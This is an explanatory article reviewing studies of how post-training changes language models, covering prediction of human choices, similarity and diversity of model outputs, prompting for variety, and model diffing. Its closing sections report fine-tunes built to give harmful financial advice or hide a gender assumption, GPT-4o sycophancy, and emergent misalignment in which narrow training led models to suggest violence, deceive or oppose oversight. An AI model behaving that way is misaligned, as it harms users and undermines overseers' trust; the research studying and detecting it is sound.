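Binz and colleagues tested how well models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families predicted the behaviour of participants set aside for testing. They compared base models with their post-trained versions using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests, did worse than their base models by 0.11. The gap was 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models, which can also process images.

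These effects are small, since even a d of 0.2 counts as small by convention. If the scores followed bell curves, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random score from the post-trained model was worse than one from the base model 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

However, base models did better in almost every direct comparison. They also did better on average in every type of experiment, with the largest gaps in reasoning and the psychology of language. A consistent difference can still have a small d because some people and tasks are harder for any model to predict, which increases the standard deviation.

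Instruction-tuned models predicted people even less well with their chat templates than without them, especially in the Qwen3 family. Leaving the templates out of the main tests therefore did not put these models at a disadvantage.

The gap has grown in newer Qwen models. For instruction-tuned versions, the average d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, so the post-trained models did not necessarily become worse at predicting people. The trend comes from only one model family.

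### More than overconfidence

One possible explanation is that post-trained models are just more deterministic, favouring the same responses as their base models but with too much confidence, like the 95% model in the example. If so, their most probable response would match the person's choice as often as the base model's does.

Binz and colleagues checked this in experiments with a fixed set of options. The post-trained models' most probable response matched the person's choice less often than the base models' did. Post-training had therefore changed which responses the models favoured, and raising the temperature could not reverse that change. Overconfidence may explain part of the disadvantage, but it can't be the only cause.

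Another likely cause is that people rely on rules of thumb and make predictable errors. A base model can learn these patterns from human writing, but training a model to reason correctly may replace them with the right answers.

### Facts about the participant and training on human choices

Binz and colleagues also tested personas by putting a short interview before each transcript, giving facts such as the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. This changed the predictions very little, with effects from d = −0.02 to d = 0.02. It made little difference even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

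Assigned roles also did little for accuracy on factual questions, but the reason may be different here. The transcript already contains the person's earlier responses, which are probably more useful to a model than the person's age or nationality. Those details might help more in predicting someone's first response.

Training on human choices worked better. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that researchers fine-tuned on Psych-101, a smaller predecessor of Psych-201. On new tasks from Psych-201, its predictions improved by an average of d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10). Fine-tuning therefore does not in itself cause the disadvantage. The training goal seems to matter more, since Centaur learned to predict people's actual responses, while assistants learn to give correct and helpful ones.

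Smaller models trained in the same way may not do as well on new tasks. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned fourteen base models with 135 million to 14 billion weights on Psych-101. On new participants in the same experiments, all fourteen beat the best model without this training, Qwen3 14B. On 18 new experiments from Psych-201, only three did. Qwen3 14B is a demanding baseline for the smallest models, but the result suggests that much of what the fine-tuned models learned was specific to the experiments in their training data.

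A person's earlier choices alone can't explain how well models like Centaur predict that person's behaviour. Critics had suggested that the models mostly continue the pattern in those choices and make little use of the task. Oh and Gobet tested this by replacing the details of what participants saw, and of the feedback they received, with generic text. The models lost about three quarters of what they had learned and did worse than chance.

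### When post-trained models predict people better

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions. They used 10,050 human decisions from games with several rounds, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to trust a seller. They also tested games with a single round and choices between two lotteries. The better model in each pair was the one whose probabilities correlated more strongly with people's decisions. The table leaves out pairs that failed the researchers' quality checks:

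| Setting | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Games with one round | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In games with several rounds, the base models still won about five times as many comparisons as the post-trained models when both models in a pair received plain text, and also when both received the chat template. Their advantage was therefore not due to the template.

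Shapira and colleagues think that post-training moves predictions towards how people ought to behave. In single-round games, people's choices are fairly close to the textbook solution, the Nash equilibrium (where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy). Post-trained models' predictions correlated more strongly with that solution there than base models' did (0.41 compared with 0.28). Over several rounds, people also return favours and take revenge, and base models predicted this behaviour better.

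This may explain why Binz and colleagues found a disadvantage even in experiments on risky choices. Psych-201 transcripts often contain many earlier responses from the same person, so most predictions resemble those for the later rounds of a game. The explanation also fits what *Spectrum Tuning* found, that post-trained models were often worse at using a person's earlier survey answers to predict the next one.

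Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested predictions about groups instead of individuals. They combined 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and personality questionnaires, and asked models what share of a group chose each answer. In simplified form, the score is

S = 100 · (1 − D(people, model) / D(people, even split))

where D is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. If people split 70% to 30% on a question, an even split is at a distance of 0.2. A model that predicts 80% to 20% is at a distance of 0.1 and scores 50, while one that predicts 95% to 5% scores −25.

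In 13 pairs of models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, and post-training began to lower the score at about 80% of the maximum possible entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is a split of about 76% to 24%. Hu and colleagues estimate that post-training added 6.46 points directly, probably because the models followed instructions better, and subtracted 1.74 points by narrowing their answers.

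SimBench's scores for base and post-trained models are not quite comparable, because it collected their predictions differently. It used base models' token probabilities but had post-trained models write out percentages, which gave much better results for the post-trained models. A model can write that 30% of people would choose an option and still almost never choose it when asked to answer as a person. SimBench therefore shows that post-trained models can describe a group's answers well, but not that they would answer like its members.

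On this test, Llama 3.1 70B scored higher after general instruction tuning (16.56) than as Centaur (8.54), and both versions beat the base model. The instruction-tuned version gained most where people agreed, while Centaur kept more of the base model's ability to predict disagreement. Which model is best therefore depends on whether a researcher wants to forecast a group's behaviour or simulate individuals.

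### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained versions strongly favoured 7. The base model also gave 7 most often, but its answers were spread much more evenly, so post-training seems to have strengthened an existing preference.

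When asked for ten numbers at once, the post-trained models spread their answers more evenly, but partly because they avoided repeats. Ten random draws from these eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average. The base models also most often produced three, while every post-trained version most often produced none.

Predictable players are easy to beat in games such as rock-paper-scissors. West and Potts had each model play against a program that used the model's probabilities to always choose the move that would beat its most likely one. A perfectly random player would break even. The 70-billion-weight base model's loss rate was 15 percentage points higher than its win rate. For the four post-trained versions, the gap ranged from 21 points, for the one with only supervised fine-tuning, to 50 points.

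People also compared four-line poems on four topics by one base model and two post-trained models, each with 70 billion weights. They judged a poem by the base model the most original on every topic, but never the most pleasant. When people simply chose the poem they preferred, the base model won on one topic and the post-trained models on the other three. Each model contributed only five poems per topic, so this is weak evidence about creative writing in general.

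None of these results shows that base models are more humanlike. People also tend to favour 7 and avoid repeats when they try to be random, so the post-trained models may have been closer to human behaviour in some ways. West and Potts did not collect numbers from people for comparison.

### Too little spread in simulated surveys

Simulated survey answers also bunched together when a model predicted answers to a survey that had not yet begun. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, gave GPT-4.1 the profiles of 1,271 Baltimore-area residents and each person's answers to 258 earlier questions. They published its predictions for 22 questions before the 2026 survey began.

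On answer scales converted to run from 0 to 1, the average variance was 0.06 for the simulated respondents and 0.10 for the real ones. The simulated respondents' standard deviation was therefore about three quarters as large. On some questions the difference was extreme. For example, 85% of simulated respondents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones. GPT-4.1 also predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but the real figure was 56%.

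The simulation was still useful for comparing questions. Its ranking of the 22 questions by average answer had a correlation of 0.71 with the real ranking. Fine-tuning on earlier survey data made it better at predicting which questions would divide people most, but its answers still varied too little. The models in *Beyond Averages* also failed to match the variation in people's answers, but they roughly reproduced people's preferences among promotions.

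The SimBench results suggest that post-training may contribute to this lack of spread, but the survey simulations do not show that it does. Bafna and colleagues did not test a base model, and Suchecki and Florès warn that their results do not establish RLHF or other post-training as the cause.

More detailed personas do not reliably make a model's answers more varied. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) asked seven chat models 100 open-ended questions. Giving the models 20 different occupations, each in a single sentence, produced clearly more varied opinions than repeating "You are a helpful assistant." Adding age, race and other details did not consistently increase variety further, and reduced it in three models. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 had almost no effect.

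Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found that personas can even make a model's answers less varied. They used Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, to simulate ten groups in the World Values Survey, such as Germans or conservatives. Its answers already varied less than people's, and describing the group in the prompt reduced that variation further. This doesn't contradict Yao's result, because Yao measured variety across 20 personas and Williams and colleagues measured it within each group. A persona can make answers more alike within a group while making different groups' answers less alike.

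Williams and colleagues also tested versions of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned on Reddit posts from each group. These gave more varied answers, often more varied than people's. But a realistic simulation must also reproduce how answers to different questions are related. In real populations, groups that score high on one question tend to score high or low on certain others. The pattern of these relationships in the fine-tuned models correlated with the human pattern at only 0.09, and the pattern in the personas at 0.16, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human data.

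## Whether different models give the same answers

Even if each model repeats a typical answer, people can get variety by switching between models, unless the models share that answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, concluded that different models' answers are strikingly similar and warned that this could make human thought more uniform. Later work supports the weaker claim that different models seem to give more similar answers than different people do, but much of the similarity Jiang and colleagues measured arises because the models were answering the same question.

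### Real requests with many good answers

Jiang and colleagues began with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They took short English requests that people had sent to GPT-4 and used GPT-4o to find those with many good answers. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 requests, 58% of them for creative content.

For the main experiment, the researchers gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and described the results for 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. They measured cosine similarity, which is one minus the cosine distance.

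The average similarity between pairs of answers that one model gave to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2.

Some answers from different models matched word for word. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." This match is not very surprising, since the same company made both models. But DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from unrelated companies, also shared phrases such as "sleek, without compromising" when describing the same iPhone cases.

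The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues collected 1,250 answers from the 25 models and plotted the answers' embeddings in two dimensions. They originally reported that the answers formed just two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

### One dominant metaphor

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test with 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, most of them newer. Claude Fable 5 read all 750 answers and listed what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers offered a choice of several metaphors. The answers contained 37 different comparisons, most of them rare.

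Jiang and colleagues shared the original study's data with the researchers, who labelled 2,150 answers from 43 models in the same way. A river appeared in 90.2% of these answers, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. Both sets of answers therefore had one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones, with no second cluster.

The original plot may have been misleading because it reduced the embeddings to two dimensions. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model. However, the 43 models were a different set from the 25 in the plot, and those 25 may have compared time to a weaver more often. Kwon and Zou also found that most answers from their 14 open models compared time to a river or a weaver.

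Correcting the description does not make the answers more varied. If 90.2% of answers mention a river, two picked at random will both mention one about 81% of the time. Among the 617 answers in the newer set that used a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river. The effective number of metaphors in those answers was 1.86, while two equally common metaphors would give 2.

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated. They think the long tail matters because it shows that models can already produce other metaphors, so a better prompt might bring them out. But much of the tail came from answers that listed several options, and five of the 15 models wrote most of those answers. In the newer set, 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in answers with more than one metaphor.

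Time was also a favourable example for the original argument. Before collecting any answers, the researchers chose eleven other topics to test, including love, silence and food. Within each model, answers about time were more alike than those about any other topic. When the researchers pooled the models' answers, time ranked third for similarity.

### How similar answers with different ideas are

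Two answers to the same request share a subject, some vocabulary and often a format, even if they express different ideas. For example, a sentence comparing time to a river is much more similar to one comparing time to a thief than to a paragraph about oxygen. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which provides little evidence about whether different models' answers contain the same ideas.

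Schaeffer and colleagues used the original study's answers to measure how similar two answers are when their ideas differ. They identified different ideas in two ways. Claude Fable 5 sorted 100 answers to each of 15 requests by their main idea, and a clustering program grouped the embeddings of answers to 50 requests. The table compares pairs from different groups with the figures that Jiang and colleagues gave for pairs of answers to the same request:

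| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, sorted by Claude | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, sorted by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Original study's pairs | 81% | 61.2% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers express the same idea. But the original pairs passed this threshold 1.9 to 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the shared request does not explain all of their similarity.

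The size of this remaining effect is uncertain. The original figures come from a side experiment in which Jiang and colleagues used a different sampling method and compared answers from the same model. The pairs with different ideas seem to come from many models. They also describe the figures as shares of pairs, but their chart may show the average similarity of answers to each request, as it does in the main experiment. If so, the ratios compare two different quantities.

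Another of the original measures is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 most alike, which came from about eight models on average. If no two models' answers overlapped, all 50 would have come from one model. If answers did not depend on the model at all, the 50 would be like a random draw and come from about 22 models. The result of eight suggests that different models' answers overlap but still depend partly on the model.

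Several of the original findings still hold. Single models repeat themselves, and Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model, using mostly newer models. Different models also have the same most common metaphor for time, and the answers in the original data were more similar than one would expect if they expressed different ideas.

Neither study shows that models are less varied than people, because neither has human answers to compare with. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so many might give the same answer. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply to the reanalysis.

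### A comparison with human answers

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, had human answers, though to different requests. They used OpenAssistant2, a collection of chat messages written by volunteers, and chose 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, most of which had at least three human answers. They then had 23 open models answer each prompt 50 times. These are the average similarities, measured with the same embedding model as in the two earlier studies:

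| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

Switching models gives more variety than asking one model again, but less than asking another person. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave more similar answers than two people did. The other eight all included a very small model that often wrote incoherent text in languages other than English.

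The table suggests that most of the similarity between models comes from answering the same prompt. Answers from different people have a similarity of 0.657, and answers from different models have a similarity of 0.750. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated requests. The rise from 0.11 to 0.657 is about 85% of the rise from 0.11 to 0.750, though this is a rough estimate because the two studies used different requests.

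The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could have affected their similarity. Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and found that the gap in similarity between one model's repeated answers and the human answers hardly changed. They also found a gap when they counted shared strings of four characters instead of using embeddings. But they did not report either check for answers from different models, so the evidence that different models give similar answers is weaker than the evidence that each model repeats itself.

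The results also varied by language. Different models' answers were more alike than people's in 12 languages, but less alike in Basque. Compared with people, models tended to repeat themselves more in languages they could translate into well. Greater competence may therefore come with less variety, although part of the pattern could be due to incoherent answers in languages the models know poorly.

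### Factual claims compared with a web search

For questions about the world, the range of facts a reader encounters matters more than variety of wording or metaphor. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured this range in 27 models from OpenAI and the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The models answered 200 requests on each of 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and K-pop. The wording of these requests, such as "write me an essay about" the topic, was based on real users' requests.

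The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B split each answer into separate claims, three sentences at a time. They then grouped claims with the same meaning, using a classifier that judges whether one sentence implies another. Two claims count as equivalent only if each implies the other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "In 1989, the Berlin Wall came down" are equivalent, but "The Berlin Wall fell" is a different claim because it does not imply the date.

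The program compared each claim only with the six that had the most similar embeddings, because comparing every pair would have taken too long. A claim joined a group if it was equivalent to at least one member, and the program later split groups that had grown too large. By an automated judge's estimate, the program left out about 14% of the claims that belonged in a group.

The diversity score is the effective number of claims, calculated from the share of claims in each group.

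A fair comparison also has to allow for claims that the sample has missed. A model with many rare claims will have more of them missing from a sample of a given size, which makes it look less diverse than it is. The researchers therefore estimated each sample's coverage, the chance that one more claim would belong to a group already in the sample:

coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) · (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

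Here n is the number of claims, f₁ is the number of groups with one claim and f₂ is the number with two. In a sample of 1,000 claims with 200 groups of one and 100 groups of two, coverage is about 80%. For each topic, the researchers randomly removed claims from the models' samples until every sample's coverage matched the lowest.

They also applied the same procedure to the first 40 Google results for each topic. The search results scored 3,110 on average, 18.7% higher than the most diverse model, GPT-5, which scored 2,621. The true gap is probably larger, because the search samples often had lower coverage than the models' samples. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5's information is 18.7% less varied than Google's, but GPT-5's score is 15.7% lower.

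The researchers also tested retrieval, in which software searches for relevant text and adds it to the prompt. Without retrieval, the average model scored about 940. Adding passages from the first 20 search results raised the score by about 660, or 70%, but it was still well below the score for the web pages themselves.

Retrieval helped more on topics associated with the United States than on most others, perhaps because the searches ran in the US region and found more varied pages about US topics. In a further test covering eight countries, the models' claims about topics from five of them matched English Wikipedia significantly better than Wikipedia in the local language. All the requests were in English, so models might select different facts in other languages.

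Larger models made less diverse claims. Small models scored about 220 points higher on diversity than medium ones, and large models about 190 points lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so repeat the same facts. Small models may instead score higher because they make more false claims, which can also raise the score. The study did not check whether claims were true, so its results on size are not a good reason to choose a smaller model.

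Newer models generally made more diverse claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 had the largest gains over the previous generation. Without a check on accuracy, it is unclear how much of the added diversity is useful.

An informal observation is consistent with this. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) wrote that older assistants feel more templated than recent ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In nostalgebraist's view, the older assistants' sentences and paragraphs vary less in length, and their answers seldom change direction partway through. These are one person's impressions. They are compatible with the high similarity that Schaeffer and colleagues found in a set of models that included Claude Opus 4.6, since answers can become less formulaic in style and still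 express the same ideas.

Wright and colleagues measured how varied each model's claims were, but not how much the claims of different models overlapped. Two models with 2,600 claims each could have made the same ones. The search results also came from up to 40 pages, usually by different authors, while each model's score came from that model alone. Pooling the claims of several models would show how much of the gap between models and search results a reader could close by using more than one chatbot.

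### Rewording the request

Jiang and colleagues tried to increase variety with min-p sampling, which adjusts the cutoff for unlikely tokens according to how confident the model is. Most of the repetition remained, and they concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method is not evidence about other methods, and that no one had shown that min-p increases variety. The experiments with MoDA showed that training can help, but Jiang and colleagues did not test a training method.

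Schaeffer and colleagues tested prompts instead. They used five new versions of the request for a metaphor:

- asking for a "creative" metaphor
- asking for an original and memorable one without clichés
- asking for inspiration from an unexpected field
- giving the model the role of a poet known for startling images
- telling the model to consider what most language models would write and do something else

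The 15 models answered each version 50 times for each of the twelve topics. All five versions increased the variety of the embeddings, and the poet role had the largest effect. With that role, one estimate of the number of independent directions of variation in the embeddings rose from 13.8 to 44.8. Longer answers can't explain this increase, because the poet role produced the shortest answers.

The effect on ideas was smaller. Claude labelled the main idea of each answer. With the most effective prompts, the share of answers with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. These figures exclude answers Claude could not classify. There were about twice as many of these as before, so many of the more unusual answers were not counted. The researchers did not test whether the new metaphors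 were any good.

The new prompts also increased the variety of each model's own answers more than they increased the differences between models. The average distance between models' typical answers did not reliably increase. Models that all receive the same instruction to avoid clichés may replace one shared answer with another.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed a prompt that asks for several answers at once. A user who wants a joke about coffee might first write "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities". The model's most probable single joke may always be the same, but its most probable list of five will contain several different jokes. The user or a program can then pick one at random or according to the stated probabilities. The model writes these probabilities as part of its answer,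 and they are not its token probabilities.

*Verbalized Sampling* bases its method on the theory that people tend to prefer familiar text, so reward models trained on their preferences learn to favour typical answers. To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability.

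If the reward includes a bonus of α times the logarithm of an answer's starting probability, the best solution for answers of equal quality is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β)

where π₀ is the starting probability. Here β multiplies the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a larger β means a stronger penalty, the reverse of its meaning in the earlier formulas. An exponent above 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, the exponent is 4, so a joke that started out twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Preference for familiar text can't be the whole explanation for the loss of variety, though, because Olmo 3 lost much of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

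The researchers tested the prompt by generating 30 answers to each request with several commercial and open models. The table compares asking for one answer at a time, for a plain list of five, and for five with probabilities. The first three rows show mean embedding distances. The other rows show people's ratings of pairs of answers, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
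|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, distance | 0.114 | 0.183 | 0.219 |
| Stories, distance | 0.222 | 0.296 | 0.347 |
| Jokes, distance | 0.300 | 0.588 | 0.625 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Measured by embedding distance, most of the gain in variety came from asking for a list. The plain list accounted for 59% of the total gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. In the human ratings, however, the probabilities accounted for most of the gain for poems and stories. The probabilities also let the user request more unusual answers, such as only those with a probability below 0.1, and this increased variety further.

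Larger models benefited more, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gaining 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as their smaller versions. In ratings by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the basic prompt lowered quality somewhat, especially in the smaller models. Having the model reason before writing the list avoided most of this loss and produced even more varied poems and stories. Asking for too many answers at once also lowered quality, so the researchers usually asked for five.

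An independent test found little benefit from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured what share of the possible answers to simple questions a model could produce in up to 100 answers. GPT-4o covered 92.8% when asked for all the answers and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. The prompt's format seems to explain most of this difference, since GPT-4o covered 76.3% with the same format and no request for probabilities. For a small Llama model, asking for probabilities in that format raised coverage from 83.0% to 89.3%, but the ordinary request for all the answers reached 92.4%.

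Asking the model for several different answers is a sensible first step, especially for short factual lists. For poems and stories, it may also be worth asking the model to give a probability with each answer. Either method makes the model write more text than the user needs, and a user who always takes the first answer may still get the usual one.

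## Finding out what a fine-tune changed

Most of the experiments so far measured something the researchers had chosen in advance, such as variety, refusals or support for one side of a value disagreement. Someone testing a new version of a model may not know what to measure, which is partly why OpenAI missed the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update. Model diffing means searching for systematic differences in behaviour between two models without knowing beforehand what they are. It works well for differences that show up in ordinary conversations, but it can miss a change that appears only with particular prompts.

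### Two ways to propose differences

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that need only the models' replies, so outsiders can use them on commercial models. Both start with 1,000 real requests from WildChat and one reply from each model to each request.

In the simpler method, paired reading, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the two replies to each request and lists how they differ. Software replaces "Model A" and "Model B" in these descriptions with a neutral placeholder, turns the descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones. Gemini then summarizes each group as one hypothesis, such as "Provides short and concise answers". The researchers assign the hypothesis to the model named in most of the group's descriptions, and drop the group if that model is named in fewer than 65% of them.

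The other method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks a long list of numbers down into features that people can interpret. Single numbers in a model's activations seldom have a clear meaning. An SAE converts a list x into a longer list of features f, then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to bring x̂ close to x, while forcing most features to be zero for any input. Because only a few features are active at a time, the texts that activate a feature most strongly often have something obvious in common. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) trained an SAE with 3,000 features, about 50 of which could be active for each word. One feature responded to exclamation marks after emotional statements.

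Kempf and colleagues ran Llama 3.3 70B on every request and reply, and applied an existing sparse autoencoder (SAE) to its activations. They counted how many of each model's replies activated each feature and kept the features whose counts differed most between the two models. Gemini labelled these features from example texts, then condensed them into 40 hypotheses. Because the activations came from Llama, the method did not examine the internal activations of the two models being compared.

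### Scoring the proposals

To check each hypothesis, the researchers collected replies to 500 new requests. For each pair of replies, Gemini judged whether the behaviour was stronger in one reply, stronger in the other, or absent. It did not know which model the hypothesis named, and the order of the replies was random. Two scores follow from its verdicts:

frequency = pairs in which the behaviour appears / all pairs

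accuracy = pairs in which the named model shows it more / pairs in which it appears

The baseline for accuracy is 50%, which random guessing between the two models would achieve. Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into one number, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, but so does one that appears in every pair and identifies the right model only 55% of the time. A tester who wants to tell these cases apart needs both scores.

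These are some of the differences the methods found:

| Models compared | Proposed difference | Method | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B and a fine-tune | Fine-tune gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Paired reading | 3.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and a fine-tune | Fine-tune gives potentially harmful advice, often overconfidently | SAE | 17.2% | 96.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and a fine-tune | Fine-tune gives much shorter replies | Paired reading | 82.6% | 94.2% |
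| Gemma 2 9B and a fine-tune | Fine-tune gives much shorter replies | Paired reading | 83.0% | 97.3% |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite releases | Preview uses more tables | Paired reading | 11.4% | 96.5% |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite releases | Preview uses more table symbols | SAE | 9.2% | 95.7% |

Other researchers had designed the Qwen fine-tune to give risky financial advice, and both methods found harmful advice. But paired reading detected it in only 17 of the 500 pairs. Differences in length were far more common, with replies averaging 68 tokens in the fine-tune and 496 in the original. A tester who looked only at the most frequent differences might have noticed the short replies and missed the harmful advice.

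For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the two methods found undocumented differences between the stable release and a preview from September 2025. The researchers confirmed these by counting replies. The share with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Many other proposed differences for this pair were less reliable, with an average accuracy of 63.4% for paired reading and 72.3% for the SAE method, compared with over 87% for the two fine-tunes.

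Neither method was clearly better. Paired reading gave broader descriptions of behaviour, while the SAE method often picked out particular symbols or words. Running both methods on two sets of replies from the same model would show how many false differences each one produces.

### A change that neither method found

The Gemma fine-tune had learned to assume that the user was a woman, without saying so. Neither method found this. They detected shorter and more repetitive replies, which were side effects of the fine-tuning but not its purpose.

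Kempf and colleagues checked that the training had worked. When asked what to wear to a wedding, the fine-tune answered as if the user were female. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat requests as likely to reveal an assumption about gender. The researchers took 200 replies to each of these 57 requests from both the fine-tune and the unmodified model. Under 7% of each model's replies assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the two. At that rate, the fine-tune's original 1,000 replies would have included at most about four that assumed a female user, and the unmodified model's would have included about as many.

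A larger check with 513 suitable requests gave the same result. Gemini's judging was also unreliable, since it counted the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one reply but not in a nearly identical one.

Testing therefore missed the assumption mainly because it didn't include the right questions. A clean result shows only that a change is rare or absent on requests like those in the sample. Requests about clothes, health or relationships might have exposed the assumption, but a tester would need some suspicion of what to look for to choose them. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internal activity could plausibly have revealed it too.

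*BehaviorBox* compares two models on the same existing text rather than on their own output. Tjuatja and Neubig recorded the probability each model assigned to every word. They trained an SAE on these probabilities and an embedding of each word in context, so its features picked out kinds of text that one model predicted better. The chat version of Llama 2 7B predicted text worse than its base model overall, but better in certain kinds of dialogue. The method needs token probabilities, which companies often withhold, and the text must contain examples of the relevant behaviour.

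### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways that are hard to guess from the training data. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence to make money quickly. This spread of harmful behaviour from a narrow training task to unrelated prompts is called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found it after training on incorrect advice in several fields, but not after training on correct advice in the same fields.

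Researchers usually measure the effect with Betley's eight open-ended questions and report the share of answers that a judging model labels misaligned. Domingues and colleagues built a more detailed benchmark, EMERGE, with 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours: abuse, hostility to human oversight, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, false claims and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 fine-tunes.

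A model trained to give bad medical advice will naturally give more of it, so the researchers removed test items from the same field as the training data. Two judging models scored the remaining answers, leaving out incoherent ones. For each behaviour, the researchers calculated how far the fine-tuning had moved the model towards the worst possible result:

Δ = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

where r₀ is the rate of misaligned answers before fine-tuning and r₁ the rate afterwards. A Δ of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer is now misaligned. The division makes increases from a high starting rate look larger. Gemma 4 31B already gave deceptive answers to 70% of the deception items before fine-tuning, so an average rise of 12 percentage points became a Δ of 0.425.

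Each dataset also had a harmless control. For 12 of the 13, the control used the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones. The control for insecure code used different prompts. The average Δ was 0.233 for the harmful datasets and −0.023 for the controls, so the bad answers caused the shift, not fine-tuning itself. However, Ministral 3 14B had a Δ of 0.275 after training on the secure code control, which suggests that training on code may have affected this model.

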